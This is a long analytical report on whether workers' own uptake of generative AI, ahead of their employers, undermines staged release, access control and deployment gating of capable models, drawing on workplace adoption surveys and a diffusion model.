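# User-led diffusion and the feasibility of staged AI deployment

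## What staged deployment is, and why user-led diffusion might defeat it

User-led diffusion is the spread of a technology through individuals' own decisions to use it, before or without a decision by their organisation. Institutional adoption is an organisation's formal decision to provide or approve a technology, usually through procurement, the process by which it vets and buys things. Generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, has entered many workplaces through user-led diffusion. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy et al., 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of public-sector workers in the EU, in which 65% of respondents used generative AI and 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. At least 46% of respondents therefore used generative AI without reporting that their organisation had adopted AI.

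In *Power to the people*, the AI researcher Karpathy described language models as reversing the usual order in which technologies spread. Electricity, computers and GPS began with governments or armies, then went to companies and reached individuals last. With language models, ordinary people got most of the benefit early, and large organisations lagged behind.

Plans for handling dangerous AI capabilities tend to assume that someone can still control how fast they spread. Staged deployment is the general name for such plans, which release a capable model gradually and under conditions rather than to everyone at once. The term covers three different practices.

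Staged release means releasing a model to successively larger groups, with observation between the stages and the option to stop. Phone makers do this with software updates. They send the new version to one phone in a hundred, wait a few days for crash reports, and update the other phones if they see nothing alarming. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the best-known AI example. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and researched it in the meantime.

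Access control is a rule that a developer or government sets about who may use a model, or which of its capabilities they may use. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. It differs from staged release because it doesn't imply that everyone will eventually get access. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who doesn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet applicants and reject those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. The Trump administration set an access rule in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, took both offline to comply (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

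Deployment gating makes use conditional on a test, an approval or a safeguard. For example, nobody may ride a new lift until an inspector has certified it, but after that everyone may ride it, even on the same day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version for AI in which a regulator uses independent tests to decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model. If the results do not satisfy the regulator, it can require more tests or stronger safeguards.

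Real launches mix these practices. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it gave a small group of partners access first and planned a general release within weeks, which is staged release. O'Brien reports that only customers approved by the Trump administration could take part, which is access control, though OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Programs also checked the model's output for signs of misuse as it was generated and could withhold it, which is gating by a safeguard.

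### Hosted and open-weight models

How much of this anyone can enforce depends on where the model runs. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT, runs on servers its provider controls, so every request passes through the provider. The provider can require a login, watch for misuse, close an account, and withdraw a capability that turns out badly. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Solaiman adds that users can more easily weaken or switch off the safety controls of a model they have downloaded, though the largest models need more hardware than most people own.

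Shevlane explains this by noting that a model is both a tool and a piece of information. A hosted service lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Once developers release the information, they cannot take it back, and recipients can pass it on. In Shevlane's account, there is also no "sweet spot" between no access and full access where developers release just enough to allow the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something close to that with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not get any text or found replacement code online and had full use of the model.

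Some developers who publish weights have begun to decide separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to release its weights. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai on a policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026. The company assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, because the filters on its servers are not included in the download. It turns those filters off when it tests every model it plans to publish. If a model matches or beats the strongest existing open-weight model in a risk area such as cyberattack, an internal ethics committee must approve the release of its weights. This approval controls deployment only until release, because DeepSeek cannot restrict access to the weights once they are public.

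### What a restriction may be for

People who defend a restricted release do not always want the same thing from it, and the differences matter a good deal later on.

A developer may stage a deployment to learn from early use. It gives a few people access, sees what goes wrong, and changes the model or its safeguards before wider release. OpenAI gave this as one purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview. It wanted to know whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their ordinary work.

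A developer may stage a release to give defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic promises the defenders of critical software "a head start" to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The launch partners included Apple, the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's safety policy, which lists "Staged release to prepare the external ecosystem" among its safeguards.

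Or the point of staging may be to keep some users out. Shevlane compares AI developers with laboratories that print DNA to order. These laboratories have to screen orders because the same machine could serve a cancer researcher or someone building a biological weapon. The screening is meant to keep certain sequences from certain customers permanently, not to learn from a pilot group or give people time to prepare, so it has no natural end date.

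One restriction can serve more than one of these ends. The restriction on Mythos Preview, for example, gave defenders time by keeping everyone else out. But a restriction can also succeed at one end and fail at another, so judging whether it worked requires knowing what it was for.

### The institution's gate and the developer's gate

The same terms are used for two different checkpoints, the institution's gate and the developer's gate. The institution's gate consists of procurement, workplace rules and the regulation of sectors such as health or finance, and it governs what an organisation's people may use in their work. The developer's gate governs who may access the model at all. Staged release and structured access (Shevlane's term for controlled use through an interface) both operate at the developer's gate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes them as "decisions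 a developer makes about its own interface". Even when a government writes the access rule, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the rule takes effect at the developer's gate.

An institution can also run a staged release of its own. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway, a server through which a company routes its staff's requests to AI models from several suppliers. A model that administrators have added but not yet enabled has the status "staged", and staff cannot reach it. Administrators can first enable it for a named list of people, each with a spending limit and an expiry date. These controls apply only to traffic that goes through the gateway.

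An employee who uses a personal chatbot account on a phone bypasses the institution's controls. The requests still reach the developer's servers, where the developer's login, usage rules and misuse filters apply as they do to any other customer. If the developer has reserved its strongest model for a few selected partners, the employee cannot use that model through a personal account.

Embedded AI reaches people when a vendor switches it on as a feature of software they already use. By contrast, many people install agents themselves. An agent is a program that lets a model act, for instance by running commands or sending messages.

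| Route to the model | Institution's gate | Developer's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Account that the employer provides | The user goes through it | The user goes through it |
| Personal chatbot account | The user goes around it | The user goes through it |
| Embedded AI in the employer's software | The employer approved the software, perhaps before the feature existed | The vendor goes through it, if the model is hosted elsewhere |
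| Agent that the user installs | The user goes around it, unless the employer controls what staff can install | Depends on whether the agent calls a hosted or an open-weight model |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | The user goes around it | None once the download has finished |

Only the bottom row, and an agent that runs on an open-weight model, escape both gates.

### The argument in five premises

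The case that user-led diffusion defeats staged deployment runs as follows.

1. Individuals take up capable AI before their institutions do.
2. What they take up includes the capabilities that the controls are about.
3. Checkpoints inside institutions therefore miss it.
4. The developer's own gate holds only briefly, because access leaks and substitutes appear.
5. The time gained is too short for anyone to learn or prepare.

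So staged deployment cannot do its job.

Karpathy's reversal is an early statement of the idea that individuals adopt AI before institutions do. Esnaashari and colleagues give one reason institutions miss this adoption: consumer tools let workers bypass the procurement process through which public bodies have traditionally received their technology. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the most precise version of the doubts about developer gatekeeping, in a mathematical analysis of when holding a model back helps. It starts from the observation that withholding delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability.

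Leakage is the use of a restricted model by people whom the access rules exclude. Solaiman notes that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their screens, their credentials or the weights themselves. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman does not conclude that gating is useless, since even imperfect restrictions make unauthorized use harder.

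A substitute is another model or route that gives an actor a capability adequate for the same purpose as the restricted one. According to Commey, actors can get one through independent development, theft, access through intermediaries, a foreign or competing release, or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs comparably. The window is the period when a capability is available to selected users but not yet to others without the same controls. The window can end well before the lag does, for example because of a leak or because a competitor starts selling a similar hosted model with weaker controls.

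The argument that user-led diffusion defeats staged deployment works only if workers bypass their employers and the developer's restrictions on access also fail. If the developer's restrictions hold, a clerk with a personal account can use only what the developer already offers the public. If they fail but institutions still control what their staff use, a hospital or a bank can at least test the model before allowing it into its own work. User-led diffusion removes that fallback, but it does not by itself break the developer's restrictions, and a state agency could steal a model's weights without it.

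Evidence can settle some of the premises more or less directly. Surveys and usage records can show whether individuals are ahead of their institutions in using AI. Whether they take up the capabilities of concern is also a factual question, but the capability has to be named first, because a worker who drafts letters with a chatbot and one who searches a rival's software for flaws both count as AI users. The premise that institutional checkpoints miss this use does not follow from the earlier premises alone. It also depends on the factual assumption that an employer cannot see or block AI use it has not approved.

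The claim that the developer's gate holds only briefly can be partly checked against the dates of leaks and rival releases. But it also depends on whether a rival model counts as a substitute, which varies by use. Commey notes that a model may be good enough to replace the restricted one for discovering vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided or getting a repair into service.

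"Too short" depends on the purpose most of all. For learning, a handful of unauthorised users may do little damage, provided the developer still sees enough to find the problems and can still turn back. Solaiman puts the time that substantial research on a system's social effects needs at several weeks at least, and sometimes years. For preparation, Commey states the condition as an inequality,

T_P < min{T_S, τ},

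where T_P is the moment at which the chosen defenders have their protection in place, T_S the moment at which a sophisticated adversary gets an adequate substitute, and τ the date of public release. If defenders need three months and the earlier of the other two events comes in the fourth, the window was long enough, whatever happens in the fifth. For keeping users out, a window of any length only postpones the day on which they get in, and its worth depends on who they are and how much harm they would have done in the meantime.

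## How far individuals run ahead of their institutions

Testing the first premise, that individuals take up capable AI before their institutions do, requires distinguishing an individual's decision from an institution's. The usual vocabulary comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962. Rogers classified adoption decisions by who makes them. In an optional innovation-decision, a person chooses independently of what the rest of the group decides. In a collective decision, the members reach a consensus. In an authority decision, a few people with power, status or expertise decide for everyone else.

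A teacher who uses a chatbot at home to plan a lesson makes an optional decision. Teachers who agree at a staff meeting to try one make a collective decision, and officials who buy licences for a whole school district make an authority decision. User-led diffusion happens when individuals make optional decisions before, or without, a collective or authority decision by their organisation.

Rogers added a fourth type, the contingent decision, which a person can make only after somebody else has made an earlier one. Office software mostly spread this way. The employer bought it, and then the clerk could decide how much to use it. Consumer chatbots removed the need for the employer's decision. But Rogers also thought that innovations usually spread fastest through authority decisions, provided the people in charge want them. So individuals go first when the people above them hesitate, not as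 a general rule.

User-led diffusion is also different from what the economist Eric von Hippel calls user innovation, in which users change a product or invent a new one. His examples include the Californian cyclists who built the first mountain bikes in the 1970s from old frames, fat tyres and motorcycle brake parts, years before manufacturers sold any. A nurse who pastes a letter into ChatGPT does not change the product. The two can overlap, since someone who downloads an open-weight model may also modify it, but the first premise requires only that people use AI, as the nurse does, not that they modify it.

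### Public-sector workers in ten countries

The fullest evidence for the premise is a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries. Esnaashari and colleagues, most of whom were at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published the results in November 2026. In a seven-minute online questionnaire, respondents reported whether their organisation had adopted AI and described their own use of three kinds: generative systems, systems that support decisions such as triage, and perceptive systems such as facial recognition.

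| Region | Respondents | Use generative AI | Say their organisation has adopted AI | Aged under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 999 | 55% | 36% | 12% |
| US | 950 | 70% | 32% | 19% |
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 65% | 19% | 41% |
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | Just over 50% | 52% |

Individual use exceeded organisational adoption in every region. The difference was smallest in the UK, but even there at least 19% of respondents used generative AI without reporting that their organisation had adopted any AI. Generative AI use among UK public-sector workers rose from 22% in the institute's 2023 survey to 55% in 2025. In the UK, the EU and the US, around 40% of generative AI users used it weekly and another 20% to 35% used it daily.

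The widest gap was in education in the EU, where 86% of respondents used AI and 22% said their organisation had adopted it. The 86% covers all three kinds of AI, so it is not directly comparable with the 65% in the table. In EU health care the figures were 66% and 12%. UK respondents in economic and financial management were at the other extreme, with 58% and 53%. Some of these groups are small, with about 230 people in EU education and about 40 in UK finance.

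There are good reasons to distrust the size of these gaps. The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people answer questionnaires for money, and are probably quicker than their colleagues to try a chatbot. Their answers were not weighted to match the workforce. Age alone could distort the comparison between regions, because the EU sample is far younger than the British one and younger respondents use AI more. The questionnaire was in English everywhere, including Poland and Portugal. The headline rate for any AI use, 74%, includes 11% who had stopped using it.

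The figures for organisations have their own weakness because they come from staff, who may not know what the IT department has bought. After ChatGPT, respondents most often named Microsoft's Copilot, which is also available inside Microsoft's office software, so some people who reported no adoption may have been using a tool their employer paid for. That would make the gap look too wide. The gap could also look too narrow, because the question about organisations covered AI in general. A hospital with a triage system could count as an adopter even if it had never approved a chatbot.

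### A random sample with no visible gap

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It uses the European Working Conditions Survey, which is based on face-to-face interviews with a random sample of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Only 12% used generative AI at work. National rates ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

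Henseke then compared AI use among workers and firms. Among private-sector enterprises in the EU with at least ten employees, excluding finance, farming and mining, 13.5% used AI in 2024. Among employees of comparable organisations, the figure was 13.8%. By this measure, individuals were not ahead of their institutions.

Equal percentages do not prove that the AI users worked at the firms that had adopted AI. But Henseke also found that, across 303 combinations of country and industry, worker use tended to be higher where firm adoption was higher, with a correlation of 0.86. That fits better with workers and firms adopting AI together than with workers adopting it on their own.

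The two surveys could both be right, because one covers public bodies in 2025 and the other covers mostly private firms a year earlier, and public bodies have stricter procurement and older systems. Still, 65% looks very high for the EU. Henseke cites a telephone survey from 2024 and 2025 in which 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in a year, and that category is broader than generative AI. The direction of the Turing Institute's finding is therefore more reliable than its size.

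### American schools

School principals are better placed than most staff to know what their institution has decided. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 principals from a list of over 70,000 US public and private schools between December 2025 and February 2026. They weighted the answers to represent schools nationally. They also randomly varied how much they offered principals to take part, which let them check whether reluctant respondents ran different kinds of schools from eager ones.

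Principals reported that teachers were using generative AI in 6% of schools in June 2022, about 20% in June 2023 and 90% in June 2025. By then, 64% of schools had offered staff at least some training in it. When surveyed, 58% of principals said their school had no written policy on generative AI, and 76% of schools had no licence or contract for AI tutoring.

The 90% is a share of schools, not teachers, so a school where two teachers use AI and fifty don't counts the same as one where everyone does. The principals were also recalling dates up to three and a half years back, and some may have misremembered, since 6% is surprisingly high for a month before ChatGPT launched.

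These principals' accounts also don't quite fit the premise, because the principals knew about the use and few had tried to stop it. Nearly half (48%) encouraged students to use AI within rules, and another 46% discouraged it without banning it. The schools had taken an informal position ahead of any written policy. Whether that counts as an institutional decision depends on what the decision is meant to do. A principal's approval may be enough to legitimise a teacher's use of AI for lesson planning, but nobody has tested the tool or read the supplier's terms.

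### American workers and firms

The most useful series on individual use across the US workforce is *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who survey a nationally representative online sample of adults aged 18 to 64. The share of employed adults who use generative AI for their job rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Use outside work is higher and grew faster, from 36.0% to 54.8% over the same period, according to the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

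The newest figures, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, show that 60.8% of working-age adults used generative AI for some purpose in August 2026, but use at work had fallen by nearly five percentage points to 40.5%, after six quarterly rises in a row. The tracker's surveys average over 4,000 respondents each, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that a separate survey by Hartley and colleagues also found a decline in use at work, while Gallup found continued growth. It is therefore uncertain whether American workers are still taking up generative AI or have paused.

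*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption of generative AI "widespread but shallow." Workers use it in many occupations, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do, so a high adoption rate doesn't mean that most people in a given job use it. According to the tracker, people spent 5.3% of all work hours using generative AI.

The main figure for firms comes from a questionnaire that the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 25.0% of businesses with employees had used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier.

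*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the bureau's question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and after that about AI in any business function. Among firms with 250 or more employees, reported AI use was around 12% under the old wording in September 2025 and around 30% under the new wording by February 2026. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and explained in the question that this was the new name. The result barely changed, from 24.6% to 24.2%.

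### Why the rates are so far apart

The 40.5% figure is a share of workers and the 25% figure is a share of firms, so the difference between them does not measure unapproved use.

In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, one firm employs 910 people and the other nine employ ten each. The large firm buys an AI tool and half its staff use it, while nobody else uses AI. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 91% of workers are employed at a firm that has adopted it, and 45.5% of workers use it. The share of workers using AI is higher than the share of firms that have adopted it, even though no worker started using it before their employer adopted it.

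The real American economy is lopsided in the same way. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ about 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are also the most likely to adopt AI. A census of firms therefore covers mostly small businesses, while a random sample of workers includes many people from large ones.

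Allen compares three surveys from late 2025: the Census Bureau's, the one by Bick and colleagues, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a fourth figure, which weights the bureau's answers by each firm's number of employees.

| What the figure counts | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | Businesses, to the Census Bureau | 18% |
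| Workforce at firms that use AI | Businesses, to the Census Bureau | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers | 41% |
| Workforce at firms that use language models | Executives | 54% |
| Workforce at firms that use AI | Executives | 78% |

Allen thinks that differences in the unit counted and the sample explain most of the spread, but they seem to explain less than that. Weighting the Census rate by employment raises it from 18% to 32%, while the executives' figure, weighted the same way, is 78%. Something else must account for much of the remaining 46-point gap.

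Part of the gap probably comes from what people take "use" to mean. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) shows how much the definition matters within a single survey of 5,512 Korean workers: 63.5% had ever used generative AI, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it in the past week. Allen suggests that businesses may read the Census question as referring to substantial use, so a firm where a few people tidy up their emails with a chatbot would answer no.

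Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Executives may know more, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The executives reported that 69% of their firms actively used AI and that they themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026, about twice the Census rate. Paying for AI is not a looser criterion than using it, so the two figures probably cover different sets of businesses.

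Whether Americans are ahead of their employers in using AI depends on which of these figures is used for employers. If 41% of workers use generative AI and only 32% work at firms that use any AI, then at least 9% of workers use it where the firm reports no use. That minimum falls to about 3% if one counts only workers who used it in the past week, which is closer to the Census Bureau's two-week period. The samples do not match exactly, so a three-point difference is close to negligible. The executives' figures do not establish a minimum above zero, because more people work at firms that use language models than use generative AI themselves.

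Early surveys found a good deal of AI use that managers had not approved or did not know about. Allen thinks this use is unlikely to still explain much of the difference, because executives report such high rates themselves. That inference is a little hasty. An executive who says the firm uses AI may mean institutional adoption, in which the firm evaluated a product and bought it, or may simply have noticed that staff were using AI.

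### From a gap in percentages to a lead in time

The premise that individuals adopt AI before their institutions do is a claim about time, but surveys mostly measure adoption percentages at one moment. A standard model of diffusion, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of goods such as televisions, shows how adoption percentages relate to timing.

Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t. Bass assumed that those who have not yet adopted do so at the rate p + qF, which gives

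dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The coefficient p stands for influences that don't depend on how many others have adopted, such as advertising or news reports. The coefficient q stands for imitation, so its effect grows with F. If nobody has adopted at the start, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

Suppose that p = 0.05 and q = 0.8 per year for individuals, and p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 for institutions. These values are illustrations, not estimates. They reflect the idea that a person can try a chatbot on a whim and show it to a colleague the same day, while an institution has to budget, consult and sign a contract, and learns more slowly from its peers.

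In the model, about 21% of individuals and about 3% of institutions have adopted after two years. For individuals, the exponent is −0.85 × 2 = −1.7, e^(−1.7) is about 0.183 and q/p is 16, so F is 0.817 / 3.92. For institutions, the exponent is −0.82, e^(−0.82) is about 0.440 and q/p is 40, so F is 0.560 / 18.6. Continuing the two curves gives the following shares.

| Years since the start | Individuals | Institutions | Difference in points |
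|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 3% | 18 |
| 4 | 63% | 9% | 54 |
| 6 | 91% | 21% | 70 |
| 8 | 98% | 38% | 60 |
| 10 | Over 99% | 59% | 41 |

Individuals reach 21% in year two and institutions in year six, so the 18-point gap in year two already corresponds to a four-year lead. The gap grows until about year six and then shrinks, even though p and q stay constant. A single survey that finds a 50-point gap therefore can't show whether the gap is widening or narrowing.

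Among other simplifications, the model assumes that adopters never stop, although some of the Turing Institute's respondents had. It also treats the two curves as independent, but a manager may buy licences because half the office already uses ChatGPT, and a hesitant employee may start because there is now a licence. Both effects would bring the curves closer together.

### Where the gap is closing

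The most recent American figures suggest that firms are catching up. Between November 2025 and August 2026, the share of firms using AI rose from about 17% to about 23% in Census data. The share of workers using generative AI on the job was 41% at both dates, though it rose and fell in between. Firms also moved faster than they had predicted. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months, and 25% were using it by November. Among firms with 250 or more employees, where most Americans work, AI use averaged 40.7% by early October, according to Willison's chart of the Census data.

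Henseke reports that the share of European enterprises using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The Turing Institute has no later figures for public bodies, but many workers in its survey described growing optimism about AI in their organisation and no plan to adopt it. The premise is best supported in public bodies and schools. Some staff may keep using personal accounts even where their employer provides a tool, so a closing gap in adoption does not mean that all use goes through the employer.

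To disprove the premise that individuals adopt AI before their institutions, researchers would need to know when each started, not just adoption rates. They could ask workers when they first used AI for their job, and ask those workers' employers when they first approved or provided a tool. If the employer's date came first in most cases, the premise would be false. Weaker evidence against it would be use that stays low until employers introduce a tool and then jumps.

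Existing research is mixed on whether workers adopt AI ahead of their employers. Henseke cites Danish work by Humlum and Vestergaard in which employers' encouragement substantially raised AI use, and employers' restrictions were a leading barrier for non-users. That looks more like Rogers's contingent decisions than optional ones. But Henseke also cites a German study by Arntz and colleagues that linked employee and employer data and found that workers were often leading adoption informally.

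The premise could also hold for one generation of tools but not the next. Anyone could open ChatGPT in 2022, so individuals started using it before their institutions did. Claude Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, so employees elsewhere could not choose to use it.

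## Whether the capabilities of concern are what spreads

The second premise is that the capabilities individuals adopt include the ones the controls are meant to cover. Adoption rates can't show whether this is true, because they count occasional and heavy users alike.

"Adoption" can mean having access to a tool, using it at all, using it intensively, or reorganising work around it. An accountant has access if they could open a chatbot, even if they never do. They use it if they have tried it on an email, and use it intensively if they give it work every day. Their firm has reorganised work around AI if, for instance, agents reconcile the accounts overnight and the accountant's job is to check the exceptions.

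The numbers fall quickly along that sequence. Almost any American office worker could have opened a free chatbot in late 2024. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that 27% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 10% had used it every workday.

Fichman and Kemerer described this pattern long before chatbots, in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999). They called the difference between how many firms have acquired a technology by a given date and how many have actually deployed it an assimilation gap. They measured a moderate gap for two kinds of software that programmers use, relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages. The gap was very large for a third kind, CASE tools, which were supposed to automate much of software design. Forecasts based on sales would have badly overestimated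 how widely programmers would use CASE tools.

Fichman and Kemerer say a large gap is likely when a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, and when it takes a lot of knowledge to use well. In a passage that the information-systems scholar Swanson quotes, they add that a gap can be defined between any two events in the process, not just buying and deploying. This helps with chatbots, where the large gap should lie between first use and reorganisation, because typing a first question takes no training but redesigning a department around AI takes a great deal of learning.

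### The case that use is shallow

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and adopting them, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades, even if models keep improving quickly.

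Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The guide also examines an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. Much of this use was transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024.

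The Turing Institute's survey of public-sector workers fits this account. Esnaashari and colleagues found that over 70% used generative AI to write emails and more than half used it to edit documents or write reports. In every profession, people were least likely to use it for direct work with the public. About 80% of users thought it made them more productive, but outside South Africa only around 40% said it had changed the scope of their daily work.

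Companies that have bought AI licences show more growth, though much of the work is similar. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, and measured output in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Between June 2025 and March 2026, total output rose about sevenfold. Among firms that already had the product in June 2025, it rose nearly fourfold. Total output therefore grew by about six times its June level, and these firms' increased use accounted for about three of those six, or roughly half of the growth.

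Use in these firms was broad. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of weekly users six months after adoption. More than half of users did documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, while executives sent fewer. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that adoption is only the beginning of deployment. But their data exclude personal accounts, so they cover use after institutional adoption and can't be used to measure the depth of user-led diffusion.

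The shallow use suggested by the figure on thinking models is partly a result of product design, which the vendor can change in a day. The same *Guide* notes that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Millions of people moved to a stronger capability without deciding to.

### Pay and jobs as a test of depth

If people were using AI deeply, one might expect it to affect their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can plausibly save time, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. Two years after the launch, average effects on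 earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%.

This result is weaker evidence of shallow use than it looks. The effect was also close to zero among people who used chatbots every day and among those who reported large productivity gains, so pay is evidently a poor measure of how much people use AI. Most users (85%) spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, which wouldn't show up in their hours. The records also stop in December 2024, before agents had spread.

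American evidence on jobs suggests otherwise. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment fell among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, but it fell no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Something other than AI adoption seems to explain the decline, at least in Denmark.

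Their comparison of workplaces says more about the premise than their results on pay do.

| What the employer did about chatbots | Had used one at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Did not encourage them, provide one or offer training | 41% | 7% |
| Did all three | 93% | 28% |

The comparison adjusts for occupation, age, gender and experience, though employers who favour chatbots may still attract workers who do too. It suggests that workers left to themselves adopt chatbots widely but use them lightly, and that daily use is much more common where the employer has acted. Work is also reorganised more where employers are active. About 17% of chatbot users there had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8% where the employer did nothing. Some of these tasks were defensive, such as teachers trying to detect homework written with AI.

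### The few who use agents heavily

Averages like these don't show how much the heaviest users do with AI. Agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and individuals can get access to these agents without asking an employer. OpenAI offers its agent, Codex, even to people on its free plan.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of people with personal OpenAI accounts used Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026, against 17.3% of those on business accounts. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of all output tokens on personal accounts. The average personal Codex user therefore got at least about 20 times as much output from Codex as the average personal user got from ChatGPT. Tokens measure volume rather than value, since an agent that rewrites a file six times produces more of them than one that gets it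 right the first time.

Personal Codex users are also asking for longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of them asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, and by May 2026, 25.6% did. Johnston and colleagues estimated the hours from the text of the requests, using an automated classifier. The figures do not show how many of these tasks Codex completed.

At most about one personal user in 400 (a quarter of under 1%) delegates day-long tasks, which supports the view that use is shallow. But OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and if the same proportion held among all of them, up to 3 million people would be delegating such tasks.

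Heavy use can also spread quickly when conditions favour it. In OpenAI's own legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of output tokens rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, then to 75% within a month. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and had training sessions, so a town council shouldn't expect use to grow in the same way. OpenAI employed or paid everyone who worked on this study and the one about ChatGPT Enterprise, and it benefits if agents look indispensable.

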